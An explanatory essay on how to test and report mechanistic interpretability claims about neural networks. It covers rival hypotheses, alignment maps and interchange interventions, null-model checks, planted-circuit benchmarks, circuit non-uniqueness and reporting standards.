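Good fits, accurate predictions and successful interventions have all supported mechanisms that later turned out to be wrong or incomplete. No single test is enough, but a researcher can combine six, each of which catches errors that others miss. The order matters because the researcher has to choose at the start which explanations the later tests will compare.

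### Step 1: Name the rival mechanisms before looking

A researcher who considers only one mechanism can find out how well it fits, but not whether another would fit better. The mechanisms being compared should differ in kind as well as in detail. Hu and colleagues recommend treating even the choice between units, features, circuits and whole populations as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still decode details of an animal's task after they excluded the neurons that were individually selective for those details, so an explanation based only on the selective neurons would have been incomplete.

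Listing the rival mechanisms first also helps in choosing the experiment. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 study of mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity on both sides of the motor cortex predicted the movement. Each side could have been sustaining its own activity, the two sides could have held duplicate copies, or each could have depended on the other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which combines two of the possibilities.

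A list of candidate mechanisms doesn't help if the right one is missing or appears in a form that can't fit the data, as when the ramping model of LIP neurons had no lower limit. An automated equation search can add candidates that nobody on the team would have thought of. Researchers who don't yet know what a network represents have to explore the data before they can list anything, but they should then test the candidates they find on data they haven't explored.

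### Step 2: Give the rivals equal flexibility

A more flexible explanation usually fits better whether or not it is true. When the competing explanations are formulas, counting their coefficients is a reasonable first way to compare their flexibility. Comparing algorithms is harder because the researcher must also specify where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables.

To test whether a network implements a particular algorithm, researchers often use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. One of these numbers is supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, such as whether adding the ones digits of two numbers produces a carry. In a test called an interchange intervention, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy that number from the second run into the first, convert the list back into activations, and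 let the network finish. The map's score is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same change to its variable. A computer adjusts the map to raise this score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test can become meaningless. If the map can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between almost any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The proof has four further conditions:

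- The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are.
- Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations must be able to produce each possible answer.
- The network must have enough units, in an order that suits the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.

Sutter and colleagues argue that large networks come close to meeting these conditions. A perfect map exists because every input produces a different pattern of activations, so a complicated enough map can work as a lookup table. It can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and store it. After the swap, it can convert the result into whatever activations lead to the required answer. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

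Such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, language models read about two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm's only variable was the order of the names. A flexible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to a Pythia model with 410 million weights, both before training and at every stage of it, although the model only started to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the match was close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

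Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes it possible for an explanation to fail. But a linear map may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. A researcher can at least test every rival explanation with the same class of maps and report the scores for several classes. This prevents one explanation from scoring higher just because its map was more flexible, but it doesn't help when the maps are flexible enough for every explanation to succeed.

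### Step 3: Predict new inputs and new interventions

Testing an explanation on held-out inputs shows whether it works only for the examples used to build it, as long as the held-out inputs differ from those examples in a relevant way. The flexible maps for the language models worked on new sentences but scored poorly when the sentences also contained new names.

Models that predict well can still contain spurious features, so an explanation should also predict what happens when a researcher changes the network, including changes that weren't used to build the explanation. For some small networks, a compact proof can guarantee a minimum accuracy over all inputs.

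The type of intervention matters too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) gives a minimal example. A network's input is 0 or 1, units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher claims that only A matters, and another that only B does. Each can set the other's unit to 0 and show that the network still gives the right answer to every input. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because each claim involves only one unit.

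Interchange interventions refute both claims. If X is 0 and a researcher gives A the value 1 from another run, the output becomes 1, but if only B mattered, it would be 0. Giving B the value 1 instead refutes the claim that only A matters in the same way. Only the explanation that includes both units fits both results. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

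Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations in ways that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Suppose the hypothesis is that a unit tracks only whether there is a carry. A researcher can replace the unit's activation for 27 + 64 with its activation for 38 + 45, which also has a carry, and the network should still answer 91. If it doesn't, the unit contains information that the hypothesis left out. In the two-unit example, if B doesn't matter, its value could come from any other input without changing the output. But if zeros and ones are equally common, this swap makes the output wrong a quarter of the time.

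Interchange interventions can still mislead, even with linear maps. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a map that connects two directions in a network that normally have nothing to do with each other. Let d be −1 when the subject of a sentence is "man" and +1 when it is "woman". Let s control the verb, which is singular when s is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 in both sentences. A linear map can rewrite these numbers as:

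u = d + s/2

v = d

For "man", u is −1.5 and v is −1. For "woman", u is 0.5. Copying the u from "woman" into the "man" sentence while keeping v at −1 gives s = 2(u − v) = 3, so the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes gender appear to determine the network's choice of verb, but only the map connects gender to the verb. Sutter and colleagues trained a map that produced this false rule in a real language model, Pythia 1B.

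They also looked in Llama 3.1 8B for the carry in two-digit addition. This case is more worrying because researchers had already proposed the carry as a real variable. Changing the carry from yes to no in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation could often produce this change. But within the plane that the map used, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by 10. When they deleted the whole plane, the model's accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the plane was barely necessary for addition even though it could be used to control the answer.

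Deleting part of a network is a useful second check, but it can mislead. Other parts sometimes compensate for the one removed, so a small loss of accuracy doesn't prove that the removed part was unused. A large loss can also mislead. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once because it disturbed other circuits further along, while permanent damage to the region caused only a temporary problem.

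### Step 4: Choose inputs on which the rivals disagree

Rival models often give the same answers on ordinary inputs, so adding more of these inputs does little to separate them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made images on which two models of human vision disagree. To produce an image that model A takes for a 7 and model B takes for a 3, they started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels to raise this score:

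min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7 being present, and A(3), B(7) and B(3) are defined the same way. The score is the smallest of A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3) and 1 − B(7). If A gives 0.95 to a 7 and 0.02 to a 3, while B gives 0.10 to a 7 and 0.80 to a 3, these four numbers are 0.95, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.90, so the score is 0.80. A high score requires both models to be confident and to disagree, so at least one of them is wrong whatever a person sees in the image.

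In the first experiment, 30 people rated 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Of the nine models, the one that best predicted their ratings had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart. On the ordinary digits alone, models trained only to tell digits apart did better. No model reached the noise ceiling. In a second experiment, with 60 people and small photographs of objects, a model that had learned what the images look like again did best.

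The choice of images therefore affected the ranking, and a researcher has to decide how much weight to give unusual images. People couldn't recognize anything in many of the images, which counted against both models without showing which was closer to human vision. The method also can't distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same output for every input. To tell those apart, the researcher has to find a case where they predict different activity inside the network. For instance, the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition make different predictions when the two numbers being added lie opposite each other on a circle.

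### Step 5: Run the method where the mechanism is absent

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were common at the time. They found regions whose activity seemed to track the photographs. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

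Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should run the same kind of check by applying their whole method to null models. The simplest is a network of the same design with random weights. Others have random weights in only part of the network, randomly rotated activations, shuffled labels or incomplete training. If the researcher tests B null models, the p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

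If 3 of 100 random networks match the real network's score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty null models are enough for a p-value just below 0.05 if none of them matches that score.

This check changed the results of some standard experiments. Méloux and colleagues used simple classifiers to test whether BERT, an older language model, represents the sentiment of film reviews. Classifiers trained on each of its layers did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only classifiers trained on the middle layers did significantly better than those trained on the random versions. Much of the information is already present in the words, and random layers preserve it.

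They also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations. The initial word representations alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random later layers reduced this to 38%, and trained layers did slightly better than random ones. The trained model therefore added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

Different null models test different claims, so a researcher has to choose one that lacks the claimed mechanism and little else. If an effect is stronger in the trained network than in a fully random one, that shows training made a difference, but not that the proposed mechanism is right. For example, a false claim that two directions are connected could easily pass this test if both directions arose in training.

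### Step 6: Run the method where the mechanism is known

Null models reveal false discoveries, but a method can also miss a real mechanism. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. Engineers understand the chip completely, and a simulation recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors as the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

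An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip physically has only one. The researchers then removed transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors left every game running, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of addition, that only that game needed, though a neuroscientist might have called one of them a Donkey Kong transistor. The methods found real structure but did not show how the chip processes information.

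The result is a reason for caution about those methods, but it doesn't prove that they fail in brains. A chip has much less redundancy than a brain, and a video game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording note that removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating one calculation.

Researchers who study language models can test their methods on networks with planted circuits. The tool Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, but most of those weights are zero, unlike those of a trained network. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic networks for *InterpBench*, 85 from such programs and one from a simplified version of a circuit others had found in GPT-2. Training rewarded a network for giving the right answer, for having the parts assigned to steps of the planted circuit respond to swaps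 as those steps would, and for keeping its answer unchanged when any other part was swapped. Without the last requirement, parts outside the planted circuit could end up carrying out some of its computation.

Gupta's team compared five automatic methods for finding circuits on 16 of these networks. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps the ones that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which parts to switch off. Earlier comparisons on circuits that people had found by hand had not made clear which of the two was better. A faster method that estimates the effect of each connection did poorly, but an improved version did almost as well as ACDC.

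These networks are small and each does one task, so testing a method on them can't show how well it handles thousands of overlapping features. Their circuits are also probably cleaner than those in ordinary models. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), there is still no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Testing on planted circuits can identify methods that are poor choices for a language model, but a method that passes may still fail on one.

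### An example with twelve months

Suppose a researcher has twelve activation vectors from one layer of a language model, one for each month, and suspects that they form a circle. The rivals are a quadratic curve and a line:

circle: x(m) = c + a · cos(2πm/12) + b · sin(2πm/12)

quadratic: x(m) = c + a · m + b · m²

line: x(m) = c + a · m

Here m is the number of the month, and a, b and c are vectors fitted by least squares. The circle and the quadratic each use three vectors, so they have the same number of coefficients. A fourth candidate is a circle with the months in random order.

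The researcher leaves out one month, fits each shape to the other eleven, predicts the missing vector, and repeats this for all twelve. The score is 1 minus the total squared error, divided by the error from always guessing the average of the other eleven months. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a negative score is worse than guessing the average. The expected scores depend on how the model really arranges the months:

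| Real arrangement | Circle | Quadratic | Line | Shuffled circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| Open arc, equally straight and curved | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.22 |
| Line | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Twelve unrelated vectors | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Half circle, half unrelated | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.22 |

The last row is the most realistic, because each month's vector also reflects things unrelated to the calendar. "March" and "May", for instance, are also verbs. A score of 0.39 could therefore be good evidence for a circle, as long as the quadratic and the shuffled circles score much lower.

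If the quadratic scores highest, the months lie in order along a curve with two ends. The circle still scores 0.67 in that case, far above the shuffled circles, so a researcher who compared it only with shuffles would wrongly report a circle. Shuffling tests whether the calendar order matters, but not whether December is next to January. If the line scores as well as the quadratic, there is no evidence of a bend. If every shape scores below zero, the vectors show no sign of the calendar order, although the model could still answer questions about months by looking them up.

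The shuffled score of −0.22 is an average over many random orders. A single shuffle can do well by luck, so the researcher should try at least several hundred and count how many score at least as well as the real order.

January and December best distinguish the circle from the quadratic. When the real arrangement is a circle, these two months account for nearly two thirds of the quadratic's error, and leaving them out raises the quadratic's score from 0.52 to 0.79. A quirk in how the model represents them could therefore decide the result, so the researcher should repeat the test with different prompts.

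If a circle clearly fits the month vectors better than the alternatives, that shows how the vectors are arranged, but not that the model uses the arrangement. Neighbouring months share weather and holidays, so they appear in similar texts, and this alone could place their vectors in a circle. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions about months with ordinary addition instead.

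To test whether the model uses the circle, the researcher could ask it which month comes two months after March. While the model processes the question, the researcher would shift its activity from March's position on the circle to June's and leave the rest of the activity unchanged. If the model uses the circle, it should answer August instead of May, and deleting the circle should make its answers less accurate. Even if both happen, the model could be getting the month from the circle and doing the calculation elsewhere, so the researcher would also have to follow the calculation through later layers.

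### Whether to start with flexible or simple models

Some researchers would begin with a flexible predictor and simplify it later, as Hardcastle and colleagues did with entorhinal neurons and Nguyen and colleagues did with receptive fields. A flexible predictor shows how much there is to explain and can reveal shapes that nobody would have proposed. Researchers who started from a Gaussian missed the pointed peaks of tuning curves for decades because the Gaussian fit so well.

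Others prefer to begin with simple forms that can fail clearly. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for simple mathematical laws that make quantitative predictions, and compare them to the laws of Kepler and Ohm. They focus mainly on training and broad statistics, so their argument applies only indirectly to the mechanism of a single network. But a simple form also has an advantage in the example of the months, because a circle predicts where a missing month should be. A table of twelve separate vectors can't do this, even though it fits perfectly.

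The simplest explanation that fits can also be incomplete. In the network with two units that copy the same input, each of the two simplest explanations includes only one of the units. Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend choosing simpler explanations when many fit the same observations, but using more varied interventions when a network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient on their own.

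Starting with a flexible model is safer for describing activations than for matching an algorithm to a network. If a predictor has fitted noise, testing it on new inputs can reveal this. An alignment map also changes the network's activations, so a very flexible map can itself perform the computation that the researcher is looking for in the network.

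## What a report of a mechanism should contain

Many different mechanisms can pass the same demanding tests. Researchers call a mechanism identifiable when the evidence their method allows rules out every alternative. Recent studies of tiny networks and of language models suggest that many mechanisms aren't identifiable. Readers can judge a claim only if researchers report what they compared, what they left out and how much the answer depends on their choices.

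### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which simpler steps, such as AND and OR, the network combined and which units carried out each step.

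They first isolated and ran each part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and 85 of these circuits gave the right answer to every test input. For each of the 85, they looked for consistent ways to read its units as logic gates, and found 536 on average, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A network of this depth could compute XOR in 56 ways using AND, OR and NOT. They tried two of these, and each passed an interchange intervention test perfectly in at least one place in the network, with 159 such places in total.

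As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number of readings, up to about four gates, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. But the two algorithms are different explanations, and both passed a test that changed the network's internal values.

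Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested every subset of small groups of units in three models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 units from a simpler question, who the main character is, into the two-step question, the model ranked Simba above Scar.

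This kind of switch worked in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of the 28, either of two subsets with no units in common could cause the switch. An author who reported that "these 12 units" produce the answer would have missed that half of them might be enough. Yavuz identified these subsets from the model's scores for the first word of each answer, without checking the full text the model would write.

### How an analyst's settings change the answer

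Two analysts studying the same behaviour can also disagree because they use different settings. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured this for GPT-2 small on a standard task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to" and should continue with "Anna". Automatic methods search the model's 32,491 connections for a circuit that does this.

An analyst has to choose a search method, a value to put in place of each removed connection, a way to score circuits and a limit on their size. Mahale took every option from published software and committed to an analysis plan before running the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

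Two randomly chosen settings led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, a large circuit in early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings, and the second most common, a small circuit in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale wrote the claims in the form that the European Union's AI Act might require from companies, and proposed that a company should file a claim only if nearly all reasonable settings lead to it. The most common claim would not meet even an 80% threshold.

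The number of circuits behind each claim shows where much of the disagreement comes from:

| Components in the circuit | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 477 | 269 | 2,153 |
| Moderate number | 36 | 283 | 657 |
| Many | 3,107 | 90 | 489 |

Most of the small circuits (74%) lie mainly in late layers, while most of the large ones (84%) lie mainly in early layers. The largest circuits contain 10,000 connections, nearly a third of the model's connections, so calling them "early" does little to locate the source of the behaviour.

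The disagreement falls to 27.1% when we compare only circuits with the same number of connections and consider only their location. But this average includes 2,692 circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same claim. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, two circuits of equal size led to different claims about 45% of the time.

The search methods found something real. The discovered circuits disagreed on location less often than random circuits of the same size, which disagreed in 38.2% of pairs. Without the adjustment for size, the random circuits disagreed less often, because those with 1,000 connections or more include every component and always lead to the same claim.

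The study covers one model and one task, and its author decided how to turn circuits into claims. The disagreement stays between 70% and 77% when the boundaries between small and large circuits are moved, but drops to 57.3% when size is left out of the claim. The missing circuits are also a concern, because one scoring method lost 0.3% of its settings and another lost 78%.

### Different circuits, possibly the same mechanism

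Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task and five Pythia models. A model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using words from four frequency ranges and a mixture of all four.

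In the largest model, two circuits for the same range shared 38% of their combined connections on average, and two circuits for different ranges shared 37%. The difference was statistically reliable, but a difference this small is weak evidence that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

Other tests gave no reliable sign of separate mechanisms. Connections found for only one range improved accuracy on the other ranges 81–97% as much as on that range. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to produce nearly all of a circuit's accuracy. When the researchers copied the internal state of one of these four models from one prompt into another, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same range.

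To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules, either copying from the prompt or using a memorised table, depending on the first symbol. In six networks where direct tests had confirmed separate mechanisms, the circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections. Connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

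The two studies conflict over whether different circuits are interchangeable. Makou and colleagues found that pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78–93% of examples. For Mahale's circuits the figure was 60.3%, and chance alone would give 59.7%. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (60.3 − 59.7) / (100 − 59.7), or about 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not versions of one mechanism.

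Neither figure is conclusive. The copying circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79–92% of examples, almost the same range as observed. A kappa near zero shows that GPT-2's circuits fail on different prompts, but two incomplete pieces of one mechanism might also do so. The smallest of those circuits have ten connections and are right only about half the time.

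The results from moving connections and internal states between conditions are better evidence and favour a single mechanism for the copying task. But most of them come from experiments that varied the words and kept the search method fixed. When Makou and colleagues tried a second method at the same circuit size, its circuits gave the right answer only 2–15% of the time in the four larger models. It is still unknown whether circuits found by different methods share a mechanism. Applying the same transfer tests to the GPT-2 circuits would help answer this.

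### What to report, and why

Authors should list the explanations they compared and give their reasons for each rejection. In the XOR network, someone who tried only one algorithm would have found perfect support for it, and a reader could not have told from the score that another algorithm would fit equally well. Authors also rely on assumptions to exclude explanations they didn't test. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten papers that used causal language and found that none had a section on these assumptions. It recommends that authors list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false.

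Readers also need to know how the authors chose units and inputs, what share they left out, and how evenly the exclusions were spread. In the GPT-2 study, 52% of the settings gave no circuit. The uneven losses matter more than that total, because they left one scoring method with over half of the surviving circuits. Neuroscientists create a similar problem when they exclude cells with low grid scores and then describe how regular the rest are.

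A held-out score is hard to interpret without the scores of the best rival and a suitable null model. Reports on brain recordings should also give the noise ceiling. Yavuz shows how a null model can mislead. In a small model that answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random units had almost no effect. This comparison made the chosen units seem to hold knowledge about the country in each question. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries changed nothing, because the units had nearly the same values every time.

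Authors should also specify how they ran the circuit to get its score. Some researchers keep only the selected connections, while others keep every connection leaving a selected component. In one of the Pythia models, the second method raised the accuracy of the same set of connections by 85 percentage points.

The residual can show errors that the score does not, such as smooth tuning curves missing pointed peaks. For a circuit, the residual is the set of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. Suppose a circuit for the GPT-2 task is right 90% of the time. If its errors are scattered, the circuit may lack many small contributions. If they all occur when the recipient's name comes second, it probably lacks a whole step.

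Authors should report which analytic choices change the conclusion, because some matter far more than others. Fixing the scoring method in the GPT-2 study lowered the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, while fixing the random selection of prompts lowered it by only 0.1 points. An analyst who only repeated the search with new random prompts would have found similar claims and missed the larger effect of the scoring method. Settings can matter even within one method. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied two settings of a common search method on a version of Llama 3.2 1B and got two circuits that shared under 9% of their connections.

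The parts that stay the same across runs are the best candidates for the mechanism. *CIRCUS* (2026) describes how to find them by counting how often each connection appears across many settings and separating a stable core from connections that appear only in some. *Certified Circuits* (2026) aims to guarantee that a circuit won't change when the dataset changes by a limited amount. Researchers should also compare separately trained networks where they can. *Position* (2026), an argument for studying how networks train, cites evidence that the layers most responsible for distinguishing a word's meanings vary with the random starting point.

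Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the circuits found by repeated searches on at least 100 resampled datasets share, on average, more than 80% of their combined connections. None of the five Pythia models in the copying study reached 80%, even though their circuits worked equally well on one another's test data. Authors should therefore report overlap with a test of whether the circuits are interchangeable, rather than treat low overlap as a failure.

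Finally, authors should report where their account fails, whether on certain inputs, in certain networks or at one step of the mechanism. For example, Wu and colleagues' explanation of networks that multiply permutations gave a strong guarantee for only about half of those networks, so an average over the successes alone would mislead readers.

### Three strengths of claim

Authors can use these results to choose wording that their evidence supports. The weakest of three useful claims is "This form describes the data." To make it, authors need a good score on held-out data, an account of what the analysis left out, and a residual with no important pattern. Other forms might still describe the data equally well.

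A report that claims one form beats its rivals should name rivals that are similarly flexible and compare them where their predictions differ. It should also show that the comparison picks the right form when the answer is known. The claim doesn't extend to forms that nobody tested. For instance, the pizza formula clearly beat the clock formula for one network that did modular addition, but an untested formula might do better still.

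To claim that a network computes in a particular way, researchers need to intervene on every step of their account. Changing an intermediate value should change the later values and the answer as the account predicts, and rival accounts should predict something different. These tests should use inputs that played no part in building the account. Researchers must also show how much the rest of the network contributes. They can make the claim for some steps and not others. In networks that add modulo 113, for example, interventions supported the account of waves in the output, but researchers still dispute how the hidden units combine the two inputs.

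Authors often claim more than a successful intervention supports. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing some activations makes the model refuse, those activations can control refusal under the tested conditions. Other parts of the model might control it too, and the model might not normally use those activations to refuse. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, the researchers judged that about half could imply more than the methods had established. That count includes claims with words such as "encodes", which some authors use loosely, so it measures ambiguous wording rather than false findings.

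Joshi and colleagues also argue that researchers can rarely verify how a network would have responded to a particular input if part of the network had been different. This seems too pessimistic for artificial networks, where a researcher can change that part and rerun the same input. Méloux and colleagues point out that after choosing a replacement value, the researcher can compute the effect exactly. The harder problems are justifying that value and showing that the result holds for other inputs.

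Some researchers doubt that the strongest claim is worth pursuing. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks. Méloux and colleagues think it reasonable to accept several explanations if each one predicts and controls the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task carries over to new conditions only if the task rules out explanations that would fail there. This is convincing for safety work, where a model may operate in situations that nobody tested. Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour on familiar inputs can make a weaker claim, which needs less evidence.

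### A specimen report

Suppose an analyst wants to claim that GPT-2 small names the recipient mainly in its early layers. A short report based on Mahale's results could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Early, middle or late layers. The results reject none of them: 47.9% of circuits lie mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in middle layers. |
| Selection | One model and one task. Of 18,480 planned settings, 2,640 failed because of a software error and 8,279 gave no circuit, which leaves 41%. One scoring method accounts for 52% of the remaining circuits. |
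| Score | Accuracy rises from 51% for the smallest circuits to 95% for the largest. There is no noise ceiling, because the model gives the same output each time. |
| Null model | Pairs of equal size disagree on location 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. |
| Residual | Circuits fail on different prompts, with agreement close to chance. Still to do: sort the failures by type of prompt. |
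| Choices that change the answer | Circuit size matters most, then the scoring method. The random selection of prompts hardly matters. |
| What stays the same | Little. The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its connections. |
| Known failures | Most small circuits lie in late layers. Still to do: other models, other tasks and transfer tests between circuits. |

The evidence supports saying that, with these methods, small circuits for this task lie mostly in late layers and large ones mostly in early layers. The analyst's claim goes further, and the evidence doesn't support it in any of the three wordings.

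### Cost and exploratory work

Repeated searches take the most computing time of any part of such a report. Makou and colleagues used about 736 hours of GPU time for their 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours per circuit. At that rate, 100 repeats would take about 1,000 hours per result. They recommend at least three repeats, which would take about 30 hours, and five for models with a billion weights or more.

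Faster methods estimate a connection's importance instead of measuring it directly. Mahale used such methods to run 1,320 searches, but the estimates add noise. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a fast estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect. A sensible compromise is to explore many settings with a fast method and check the main result with an exact one.

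Most of the other items take little work to report, because the researchers already know which explanations they tried, which units they dropped and where their account failed. Writing this down takes a page or two.

A stronger objection is that reporting rules would slow exploratory work. Researchers would probably follow fewer early leads if they had to complete a full report for each one.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, call for shared guidelines but take this objection seriously. They think free exploration was right for a young field, and they want the guidelines to set only minimal requirements, much as biologists did in 2001 for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. They also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Their proposal includes a public platform for replications, negative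 results and partial findings that don't fit in a paper, so researchers could share early work without presenting it as settled.

Requiring less for weaker claims would further protect exploration. A researcher who reports an interesting pattern could state how they found it, what they left out and where it fails. The full set of items would apply only when someone claims that a network computes in a particular way, or asks a regulator to rely on that claim.
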